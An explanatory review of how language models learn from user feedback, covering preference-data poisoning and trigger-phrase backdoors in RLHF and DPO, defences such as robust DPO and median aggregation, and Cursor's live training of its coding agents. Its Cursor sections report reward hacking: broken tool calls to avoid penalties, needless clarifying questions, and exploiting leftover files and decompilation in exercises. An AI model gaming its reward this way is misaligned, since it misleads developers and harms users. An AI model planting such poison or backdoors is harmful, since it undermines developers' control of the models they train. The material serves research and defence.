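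The false facts mostly affected the model's answers only in multiple-choice tests. When the researchers asked open-ended questions about what a wag was or how the S&P 500 was doing, the model answered much as it had before, even after training on sets with up to 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers, but one user among many is unlikely to supply half of a developer's feedback.

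The insecure setting, by contrast, appeared in open-ended answers with only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write the code both ways, so training only had to make the insecure way more likely, whereas a new fact had to replace what the model would otherwise have said. If they are right, the danger is greater for agents than for chatbots that answer factual questions, because much of an agent's work is choosing between procedures it can already carry out, such as whether to run the tests or whether to ask before deleting a file. But the experiment covered only one insecure setting in one programming language, so this is still a guess.

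The training method also made a large difference. With DPO, which learns from pairs of replies, the poisoned answer appeared in 11% of the multiple-choice tests about invented animals and in 5% of open-ended answers. The researchers call this comparable to the KTO result and conclude that the weakness doesn't depend on the method. Their results support a narrower conclusion, since 11% is much closer to the untrained model's 5% than to 51% or 65%.

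The researchers built the attacker's logs themselves and assigned his votes automatically, rather than attacking a commercial system. A company may discard suspicious votes, train on only a sample of them, or combine them with other rewards, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. It may also limit how much data it takes from each account, but the limit has to be tight. OpenAI's cap of 200 prompts per account for InstructGPT would have let in every poisoned example in this experiment.

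### Why more honest votes may not help

Mixing the false examples into a larger training set did not stop the attack. When the researchers trained the model on 100 false-news examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, which cut the poisoned share from 10% to about 1%, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time.

Honest votes can outweigh an attacker's only if they concern the same question. The attacker supplied 10% of all the examples but probably every one that mentioned wags, because ordinary users do not vote on them. Another 8,000 votes on recipes and history essays would include none against him. Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that ordinary feedback does not cancel a consistent push because it pulls the model in unrelated directions. They did not try the attack on a subject that many honest users also vote on, where honest votes should dilute the attacker's more effectively.

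A small amount of poisoned training text can also change a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training text in which a trigger phrase was immediately followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

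They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour. The poisoned examples taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger phrase. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Like the wag, a trigger phrase is something nobody else mentions, so clean data doesn't train the model out of the response.

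These attackers wrote the training text themselves, which gave them far more power than someone with a thumbs-up button. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a planted response. They did not test whether a response planted at the start would survive the safety training that commercial models later go through. Their result makes it more plausible that a fixed number of bad votes could matter in a large system, but doesn't show that it could.

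Earlier work on poisoned preferences also assumed that the attacker could write the data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added complete preference pairs to two public RLHF datasets, where they made up 1% to 5% of the data. The new pairs favoured replies that praised, or in other runs criticised, a chosen name such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer. In 80 to 95% of comparisons, a reward model trained on the altered data preferred such replies to the ones people had originally liked, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%. Training a language model against that reward model amplified the effect, and in most runs a single round doubled how often the language model mentioned the name with the intended sentiment.

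The poisoned replies resembled normal ones so closely that Baumgärtner and colleagues considered automatic detection ineffective. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data helped, because the same poisoned examples did not reach both. KTO and DPO have no separate reward model, so a developer who uses them cannot split the data this way.

### Telling helpers from trolls

The obvious defence is to find the users who vote in bad faith and ignore them. Meta tried this with a chatbot that it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the report that introduced the chatbot, describes a plan to train it on users' conversations in successive large batches rather than live. The model is long obsolete, but its users' behaviour is still informative.

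In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) first worked with simulated trolls. A program had to learn from users' labels whether messages were safe or offensive. Half the users labelled honestly, and the other half gave the wrong label 80% of the time. To find the trolls, the researchers trained a model on part of the data and used it to predict the remaining labels. They could then delete each label that disagreed with the prediction, delete everything from users whose labels disagreed too often, or do both.

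They also tried a subtler troll, the "gaslight troll", which submitted only offensive messages that were hard to recognise and labelled them all safe. The table shows how often the finished program was wrong.

| Defence | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Delete suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Delete suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Delete both | 12% | 28% |
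| Delete all troll data, known in advance | 8% | 5% |

Combining the two kinds of deletion recovered most of the accuracy lost to ordinary trolls, but all three methods made matters worse against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues think this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of the difficult kind, so the program had nothing to compare the false labels with. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* would have the same advantage. If he alone votes on wags, a model trained on half his votes will predict the other half correctly, and he will look like a reliable user.

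Real users were careless more often than malicious. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, classed about 30% of BlenderBot 3's users as adversarial or toxic, using an automatic filter and a cut-off they admit was fairly arbitrary. Yet much of these users' feedback seemed genuine. Paid workers judged that 81% of the replies this group liked were good, compared with 92% for other users. Dislikes were much less reliable. The workers found nothing wrong with 53% of the replies users had marked as nonsensical.

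Removing suspicious users therefore achieved little. A reward model trained on all the votes predicted the paid workers' verdicts with 80.7% accuracy, and removing the users who disagreed with the model too often raised this to 82.0%. Meta's retrained chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, improved considerably, with evaluators rating 94.4% of its responses good, against 85.3% for the original. But it had also learned from paid workers' labels and existing safety datasets, so the filter explains little of the improvement.

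This kind of filter also needs a history for each user, and an attacker can avoid having one by opening new accounts. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, spread a fixed set of manipulated ratings over different numbers of accounts. When the attacker reused accounts heavily, their detection score ranked a manipulating account above a comparison account about 80% of the time. With the ratings spread over the most accounts, it did so 50% of the time, no better than chance.

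### Correcting for wrong votes

Another approach keeps all the votes but allows for some of them being wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each vote has the same probability ε of being the wrong way round. Let L(A, B) be the loss that ordinary DPO assigns when the recorded vote prefers A to B. This loss is small if the model already leans towards A. They replace it with

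[ (1 − ε) · L(A, B) − ε · L(B, A) ] / (1 − 2ε).

With ε at 10%, this is 1.125 times the ordinary loss minus 0.125 times the loss for the opposite vote. To see why it works, suppose A really is better. In 90% of cases the vote is correct and the formula gives 1.125 L(A, B) − 0.125 L(B, A). In the other 10%, A and B are swapped. In the weighted average of the two, the L(B, A) terms cancel, leaving L(A, B), the loss that error-free votes would have produced.

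The correction comes with some loss of accuracy because noisy votes contain less information. The guaranteed limit on the trained model's error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of votes that are wrong. That factor is 1.25 when 10% of votes are wrong and 5 when 40% are. At 50%, the votes contain no information about which reply is better, and the formula divides by zero.

Coordinated votes break the assumption behind the formula. In *LLM Hypnosis* the attacker supplied 10% of the examples, so a developer might well set ε at 10%. But the error rate on wags was 100%, so there were no correct votes to cancel the false ones. The correction can even help the attacker. Ordinary DPO pushes less and less as the model comes to agree with a vote, while the corrected version never stops pushing. In effect, a unanimous vote despite an assumed 10% error rate counts as evidence of an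 even stronger preference. Fake accounts make this worse because one person can use them to create a unanimous vote.

A simpler variant, conservative DPO, adds the second term instead of subtracting it:

(1 − ε) · L(A, B) + ε · L(B, A).

Chowdhury and colleagues object that this method is biased even when errors are random. It does limit the damage. With ε at 10% and every vote favouring A, the loss is lowest when the model's implied preference for A is 90%, though that is still a strong preference for a false claim. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers a more flexible way to model uncertainty about people's preferences, but it is also designed for noisy votes rather than hostile ones.

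*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses an attacker who cannot add anything to a dataset but can choose which of its votes to reverse. In reply, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, delete the votes whose reversal would do the most harm, without trying to identify which ones the attacker actually reversed. For the simple class of models they study, reversing a vote shifts each training step by a fixed amount, which is larger the more the two replies differ. A developer can therefore rank all the votes by potential harm before training and remove the top K, where K is the largest number of reversed votes she expects.

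They tested this on 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit after reversing 30% of them, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far the trained model ended up from one trained on clean data. When the attacker had reversed the most influential votes, deleting them cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Deletion helped much less against an attacker who steered the model towards a chosen target, reducing the distance from 0.130 to 0.118 when training with and without deletion both included a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

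The method discards good votes along with bad ones, and in milder attacks losing the good votes could do more harm than the attack. The proofs cover only models much simpler than a chatbot. The guarantee also fails if the developer sets K too low, which is easy to do when an attacker can keep opening accounts. It does not cover a user who writes his own prompts, as in *LLM Hypnosis*, because he is adding new examples rather than reversing existing ones.

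### Limiting any one rater's influence

A developer can also limit each person's power by combining votes with the median, the middle value when the votes are in order, instead of the mean. Suppose 100 people report how strongly they want an assistant to recommend a product. Ninety-nine report 0 and one reports 100. The mean is 1 and the median is 0. If that one person reports 10,000 instead, the mean rises to 100 and the median is still 0.

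Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the idea of strategyproofness to RLHF. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result she likes better by misreporting her preferences. Neither of the two existing methods they examined was strategyproof. They proved that, under one of them, a single dishonest rater could make the trained model almost as bad as possible. In their example, she exaggerates her preference about a feature that no other rater cares about.

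Their own method estimates a separate reward function for each rater from that rater's comparisons. It then takes the median across raters for each feature of a response and picks the policy that scores best under a cautious estimate of those medians. They prove that a rater can gain only a little by lying, and that this gain shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons.

The drawback of this protection is that a median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If 60 people report 0 and 40 people report 10, the mean is 4 but the median is 0, so the 40 have no effect on the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove a more general limit: with k raters, any fully strategyproof method can, in the worst case, deliver as little as 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best policy would. This follows from a classic theorem about elections, under which a voting rule nobody can manipulate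 must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Their method avoids the limit only by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others.

It also needs far more data from each rater than someone who occasionally presses a thumbs-up button will provide. The guaranteed limit on its error includes a term proportional to k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters, d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons from each rater. With 100 raters and 10 features, each rater has to make 100,000 comparisons before k√(d/n) falls to 1.

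*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a more favourable result for ordinary RLHF. RLHF comes close to a strategyproof voting rule if raters always vote decisively, meaning that they can misreport which reply they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. However, strategyproofness only limits what a rater can gain by lying from one account, so it doesn't protect against someone who votes from a hundred accounts.

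The next table adds fake accounts that all report 100 to the 99 honest people who reported 0.

| Fake accounts | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 50 | 33.6 | 0 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 100 |

Fake accounts shift the mean rating gradually as their number grows. The median does not move until they match the honest accounts in number, and then the fake ratings determine it. On a subject that few honest people rate, very few fake accounts are enough to reach that point.

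Community Notes, which lets users of X attach corrections to posts, is a realistic comparison. X publishes a note when people who usually disagree both rate it helpful, a rule meant to stop one faction from controlling the outcome. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports simulated attacks on a reconstruction of X's scoring system, in which newly opened accounts tried to get pending notes published. Attacks using up to five accounts succeeded for 2% of the notes, those using up to ten for 32%, and those using up to twenty for 70%.

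### Checks from outside the votes

Some systems try to learn which raters to trust. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) presents a method that can ignore a rater, or reverse the votes of one who is consistently wrong so that those votes become useful. The method needs an honest majority, and without one it can settle on the opposite of what people want. It may also treat a minority with different values as liars and reverse their sincere votes.

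*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) proves that if liars are in the majority on particular subjects, no way of combining the feedback can recover the truth, even if honest people are the majority overall. The feedback does not contain the information needed, so the learner has to check some answers against an outside source.

Paid workers can provide such a check. When Meta trained its reward model on about 23,000 labels from paid workers instead of 94,000 votes from users, accuracy rose from 82.0% with the filtered votes to 88.8%. The comparison favours the workers somewhat, because accuracy was measured against other workers' labels.

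Random checks are less suited to catching a small attack. A reviewer who read 300 random examples from the set with 100 poisoned and 10,000 ordinary ones would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. She would probably notice a contrived conversation like those in *LLM Hypnosis*, because they look odd, but she might miss the natural-looking replies in *Best-of-Venom*. If there were 200 poisoned examples among a million, she would have to read about 15,000 for the same chance of seeing one. It is unknown whether 200 would still change a model at that scale, since Hillel and colleagues never mixed the attacker's examples with more than 10,000 ordinary ones.

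## What users do as a reward: Cursor's coding agent

Programmers judge AI-written code by keeping some of it and throwing the rest away, even if they never press a rating button. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, records these choices and trains its own models on them. It first did this with Tab, which suggests the next small change while a programmer types. By March 2026 it was using a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands to carry out a request.

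### When to show a suggestion

Cursor Tab predicts what a programmer will do next each time she types a character or moves the cursor. If it is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and she can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a company post from September 2025, that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. They wanted it to show fewer unwanted suggestions, which break a programmer's concentration. A smarter model would solve only part of the problem, because the code on the screen sometimes doesn't contain enough information to predict what she will do next.

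GitHub Copilot, a competing product, had a separate filter for this in 2022. It calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to train Tab itself to hold back. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the idea with three rewards:

- 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion
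- −0.25 if she rejects it
- 0 if Tab shows nothing

If p is the chance that she accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The average reward is above zero only when p, the chance that the user accepts the suggestion, is more than 25%, so below that level Tab does better by showing nothing. With these rewards, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. To use a different threshold t, a developer can set the rewards at 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one, which makes the average p − t. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another part of the code and suggest more there.

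The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers got about as much help as before with fewer interruptions. For example, if the old version showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 30, while rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

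A developer also has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of this training that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user edits something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. This rule also records a rejection when a programmer stops to answer the phone, even though she may never have read the suggestion.

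### Fresh data and large batches

Tab learns by a policy gradient method, which tries actions, observes the rewards and makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. It estimates how to change the weights from the average of

R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a|s).

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did, R is the reward, and π(a|s) is the probability the model gave to that action. The last factor, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

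The average has to cover the current model's own actions, which researchers call on-policy data. Suppose yesterday's version often made long suggestions, users rejected most of them, and training has since made them rare. Training on yesterday's log again would make long suggestions even rarer, although the few that remain may be good. The log would also contain no reactions to anything that only today's version does. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before the next training step. For Tab, this took between one and a half and two hours. RLHF avoids this delay because its reward model can score new answers without users' reactions.

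For Composer the cycle takes about five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*:

1. Cursor serves the current version and logs how users respond to its work.
2. It converts these interactions, which run to billions of tokens (short pieces of text), into rewards.
3. It uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, whose tasks come from its own engineers' coding sessions.
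5. If nothing has become significantly worse, it releases the new version and starts again.

This live training supplements much more training in simulation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes virtual machines that imitate a programmer's computer and give the agent the same tools it has in the real product. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent, and that a model built to play the user would introduce errors. Training on live use avoids those errors.

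Real users' reactions are noisy. Whether a programmer keeps an edit depends on her patience, the difficulty of the job and whether she has changed her mind. Suppose 10% of replies to the agent are complaints, and a better version would reduce this to 9.7%. In a batch of 1,000 replies, chance alone typically shifts the rate by about one percentage point, which hides the improvement. In a batch of a million, chance shifts it by about 0.03 points. Cursor therefore needs large batches. This may hinder its plan to tailor Composer to particular organisations, because a single organisation produces far fewer reactions than all of Cursor's users.

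### What the results measure

Cursor tested its live training of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test and published three results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long the user waits) | −10.3% |

All three moved in the right direction, but the first two changes are small, and Cursor gave no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain how the company measures the quality of an agent's work. It checks what fraction of the agent's changes remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. It also has a language model read the user's replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error message.

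Kept code is better evidence than a thumbs-up in one respect, because a programmer has good reason to remove code that doesn't work and little reason to keep it out of politeness. But she can only remove faults she notices. A program with the insecure setting from *LLM Hypnosis* runs normally, so the programmer may well leave the code in place, and training would then reward the agent for it. The measure can also count good code as bad, for example if a programmer deletes it because her company has dropped the feature.

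The follow-up measure counts complaints, so it misses users who give up or fix the code themselves without complaining, though the persistence measure does pick up those fixes. Latency matters to users, but it isn't evidence of quality, because an agent can finish sooner by checking less of its work.

The company's answer, described in Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, is to watch several measures and look for consistent movement across them. This works when a problem affects only some of the measures. But an unnoticed security hole can make all three look better, because the code stays in place, nobody complains, and an agent that skipped the security check finishes faster. The A/B test also shares a weakness with the one that misled OpenAI in April 2025, since both judge the model partly by the behaviour that training rewards.

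Neither of Cursor's posts on live training discusses users who might keep bad code on purpose. Large batches dilute the influence of any one account, but Hillel and colleagues found that dilution gave little protection on a subject that only the attacker brought up.

### Broken tool calls

Composer sometimes writes a tool call incorrectly, so the tool cannot run. Cursor at first discarded these examples from the training data. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because broken calls never led to a penalty.

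A simple reward shows why this paid. Suppose a successful attempt earns +1 and a failed one −1. If the chance of success is p, the average reward for trying is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

A broken call produces no training example, so its reward is 0. Breaking the call therefore gives a higher average reward than trying whenever 2p − 1 is below zero, that is, when success is less likely than failure. On a task with a 30% chance of success, trying gives an average reward of −0.4.

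Training discarded the broken calls, so it never rewarded them directly. But it made attempts at hard tasks less likely, because these usually failed. Since the probabilities of all the model's possible actions must add up to one, other actions became more likely, including broken calls. The arithmetic is the same as for Tab, where Cursor deliberately gave a reward of 0 for showing nothing so that the model would make no suggestion when one was unlikely to be accepted. With Composer, the zero was an accident, and it discouraged the agent from attempting the hard tasks that programmers most need help with.

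Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, the same as a failed attempt, trying is better whenever there is any chance of success. If it scored only −0.5, a broken call would still be better than trying on tasks with less than a 25% chance of success.

### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Jackson and colleagues write that a "quirk" in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and that without intervention the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. They don't explain the quirk, but one possibility that fits their description is that the reward did not penalize questions, however many the agent had already asked. With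 the +1/−1 scores, an edit with a 40% chance of success has an expected score of −0.2, while a question scores 0, even if it is the tenth.

This problem is harder to fix than broken calls, which are always mistakes, because programmers often want clarifying questions. A request may be ambiguous, and a wrong guess can waste an hour. If the penalty for asking is too small, the agent keeps asking, and if it is too large, the agent edits code it has misunderstood. Cursor noticed the decline in editing through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but hasn't published the new formula. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists separate tests for the two errors, one checking how the model handles ambiguous requests and another checking whether it edits code when the user has only asked a question.

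### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because it can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects data and converts it into rewards. But they argue that hacks are harder to get away with than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and won't tolerate cheating, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

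The two cases that Cursor disclosed only partly support this argument. Real users received the broken calls and the needless questions, yet the rewards calculated from their behaviour still favoured both. Cursor's engineers noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward. If they hadn't, the five-hour cycle would have kept making the problem worse. The argument also depends, as Jackson and colleagues say, on a reward that "truly captures what users want", and reward hacking happens when the reward fails to do so.

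Cursor has also caught hacks in simulation by monitoring its models. While training Composer 2 on simulated tasks, Cursor saw it begin to write long passages of reasoning into code comments, or to use the command line in place of all its other tools. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out how the missing function had been declared. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor discovered both with monitoring tools that use AI agents. Real users would probably not have objected to either, since a programmer who had lost code might be glad to have it recovered this way. It was cheating only because the exercise was meant to teach the model to write the feature itself.

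Live use has a clear advantage over simulation because the model trains in the same setting where it is used. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that the model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Real users also provide evidence that the developer didn't plan for, such as complaints about a fault that no test covers. Jain reports that checks on live traffic catch cases in which an automatic grader accepts the output but developers find it worse to work with.

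Users can therefore help expose a hack if they can see its effects and if somebody at the company looks at evidence beyond the reward. They can't help with hidden faults, such as the false booking confirmations in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. In live training, every hack also harms users until the developer corrects it, whereas a hack in simulation wastes only computing time.

### Longer tasks

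When Cursor described the five-hour cycle, most exchanges with Composer were short, and users usually responded within an hour of an edit. Cursor expected agents to work in the background for longer and return to the user only every few hours. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished piece of work rather than a single edit.

An agent that hands work back to the user every ten minutes can get feedback 24 times in four hours, while one that works for four hours first gets it once. Collecting a large batch of feedback on longer tasks therefore takes more users or more time. A six-hour task also takes longer than the training cycle, so Cursor may have replaced the version that did the work before the user judges it. The company would have to release new versions less often or train on older data. Some bugs appear much later still. At one release every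 five hours, a bug that a programmer discovers after 30 days comes from a version 144 releases old.

A verdict on a whole task also gives little information about which step went wrong. In simulated training, Cursor applied the final reward to everything Composer 2 had written during a task, including the summaries it made for itself. This penalizes good steps in failed tasks and reinforces mistakes in successful ones. With enough examples these errors tend to average out, but long tasks provide fewer examples.

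For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a way to correct single steps. Suppose the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error, and then completes the task with hundreds of valid calls. The final reward barely reflects the mistake. Cursor goes back to the point just before the bad call, inserts a reminder that lists the available tools, and has the model recalculate the probabilities of its next action. The reminder makes the wrong tool less likely. Cursor then trains the model, at that step only, to bring its probabilities without the reminder closer to those with it. Cursor creates these reminders itself, so it can correct a known type of error without waiting for a user to complain.

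Cursor's newer models also learn from users' data as examples of how people and agents work, which doesn't require a new release every few hours. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (July 2026) says that the company and SpaceXAI trained this larger model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with agents. The training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's own code, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, one of the tests that Cursor had used to check each new version of Composer before release. Cursor removed the code from the data for future models and began a larger update of the test.

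SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build in November but kept its agent harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. The announcements of Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 don't mention the five-hour cycle, so it is unclear whether either model learned from live use in this way.

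## Learning from the user's next message

When a programmer deletes an agent's code, Cursor can tell that something was wrong with it, but not what. Users often explain the problem when they reply in writing. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* gives the example of a user who writes "You should have checked the file first". A signal is evaluative if it shows how good an action was, and directive if it shows what to do differently. A thumbs-down is purely evaluative. A correction is usually both, but a developer who converts it into a single score keeps only the evaluative part.

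Users often tell chatbots what to change but rarely praise them. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of the messages, the user returned to the same task with some kind of feedback, such as "make them creative". Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, since people who have what they want usually stop writing. Researchers disagree about how useful this feedback is for training, but several groups have built systems that learn from it.

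### Rescoring the first answer

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) describe a way to turn a user's reply into a weight update without a rating, a reward model or a corrected answer in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." Most models can correct themselves after reading such a complaint, but the correction doesn't carry over to later conversations. The method trains the model to give the answer it would have given if it had seen the complaint before responding.

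It works in four steps:

1. The model answers, and the system records the probability it gave to each token.
2. When the user replies, the system adds the reply to the original prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer.
3. The same model reads this longer prompt and recalculates the probability of each token in its old answer. It does not write a new one.
4. Training makes tokens more likely if their probability rose after the model read the reply, and less likely if it fell.

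The size of the push on each token is its advantage,

A = log[ π(token | context, reply) / π(token | context) ].

The context is the conversation up to that point, including the part of the answer that comes before the token. In an invented example, the model gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.60 without the user's complaint and 0.15 with it. The comma's advantage is log(0.15/0.60), or about −1.39. If the probability of "YES" itself rises from 0.70 to 0.84, its advantage is log(0.84/0.70), or about +0.18. The method can therefore penalize the comma without penalizing the correct word "YES", whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer.

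The advantage replaces the reward R in the policy gradient formula that Cursor used for Tab. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the method self-distillation. In ordinary distillation, one model learns to imitate another, usually a stronger one. Here the model learns to imitate the predictions it makes after reading the user's next message, much as Composer 2.5 learned to imitate the predictions it made with Cursor's reminders. If training succeeded completely in the example, the model would give the comma a probability of 0.15 without having read any complaint.

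The model supplies its own target, so the target moves as the model changes. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, describes an earlier version that learned from error messages and similar feedback. It kept the target steady by either averaging the model's weights over time or blending the target with the original model.

A reply unrelated to the answer should cause almost no change, and this held in the examples that Kleine Buening and colleagues published. When a user asked "What is 27*4?" after the model had drafted an email, the advantages were close to zero throughout. When another user asked for a more formal version of an email, informal words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got large negative advantages. The researchers chose the 24 examples as illustrations, so the examples don't establish how often a reply produces the wrong advantages.

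### The user's hidden reward

RLHF uses a reward model to estimate what people want. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that self-distillation can maximise a user's reward without estimating it, under two assumptions they call idealised. Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's reply, and let r(x, y, o) be the reward the user gets from that answer followed by that reply.

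- The user chooses replies in proportion to p(o|x) · e^r. In other words, she favours replies that bring her a higher reward, starting from how likely each reply would be in that conversation anyway.
- The model treats the reply as evidence exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, so an answer becomes more probable to the extent that it would have made this reply likely.

The advantage of a whole answer, averaged over the replies the user might send, is then

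r(x, y) − log Z(x, y),

where r(x, y) is the user's average reward from the answer, and Z(x, y) is the average of e^r over the replies that p(o|x) makes likely.

However, Z also depends on the answer. Suppose a user values an accurate answer ten points more than a sloppy one, whatever she writes next. The accurate answer's r is ten points higher, but so is its log Z, and the two increases cancel. The average advantage therefore ranks answers by reward only if log Z is the same for all of them. That is a strong condition, and the argument already relies on two unrealistic assumptions, so experiments provide better evidence for the method.

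### Results from 14,000 conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations with about 50,000 user replies. The conversations came from a subset that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. The table gives the models' scores before and after training. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges which model's answer is better. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the hard prompts, from Arena-Hard, cover mathematics and coding.

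| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Olmo3-7B, instruction-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, also preference-tuned | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |

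Most of the gains are small, and the researchers give no margins of error for them. The exception is Qwen3-4B, whose AlpacaEval score rose by 8.2 points while its score on hard prompts fell. The researchers suggest that smaller models interpret replies less reliably. They also chose the learning rate for all four models by testing several on Qwen3-4B, which may have given that model an advantage. The last row is encouraging because a developer could skip the filtering and still get a smaller gain.

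GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers in these conversations, so the models might have improved just by picking up the style of those systems. The researchers tested this by training Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers directly. Its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so plain imitation cannot explain the gain. A stricter test would have been to shuffle the users' replies between conversations, which would have shown how much of the gain depended on what users wrote.

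Self-distillation gives a model far more detailed feedback than one score per answer, but the model doesn't always learn better from it. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) used mathematical problems to compare it with GRPO, a method that scores several complete answers to a question and favours those that beat the group's average. GRPO generalised better, and self-distillation deteriorated considerably when the training data changed from one kind to another. The hindsight used in self-distillation came from correct solutions rather than users' replies, but the finding still matters for a model that learns continuously from users, because they often change the subject.

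### Adapting to one user

The same method can fit a model to one person. Another experiment used a simulated user who wanted concise, casual summaries suitable for beginners. After 50 replies, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's in more than 85% of comparisons, and after 200 replies, in more than 95%. Training worked as well as describing the user's preferences in the original model's prompt, and sometimes better. When the researchers reversed the preferences after 250 replies, the model soon adapted to the new ones. Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the summaries, so real people might have noticed less of a difference.

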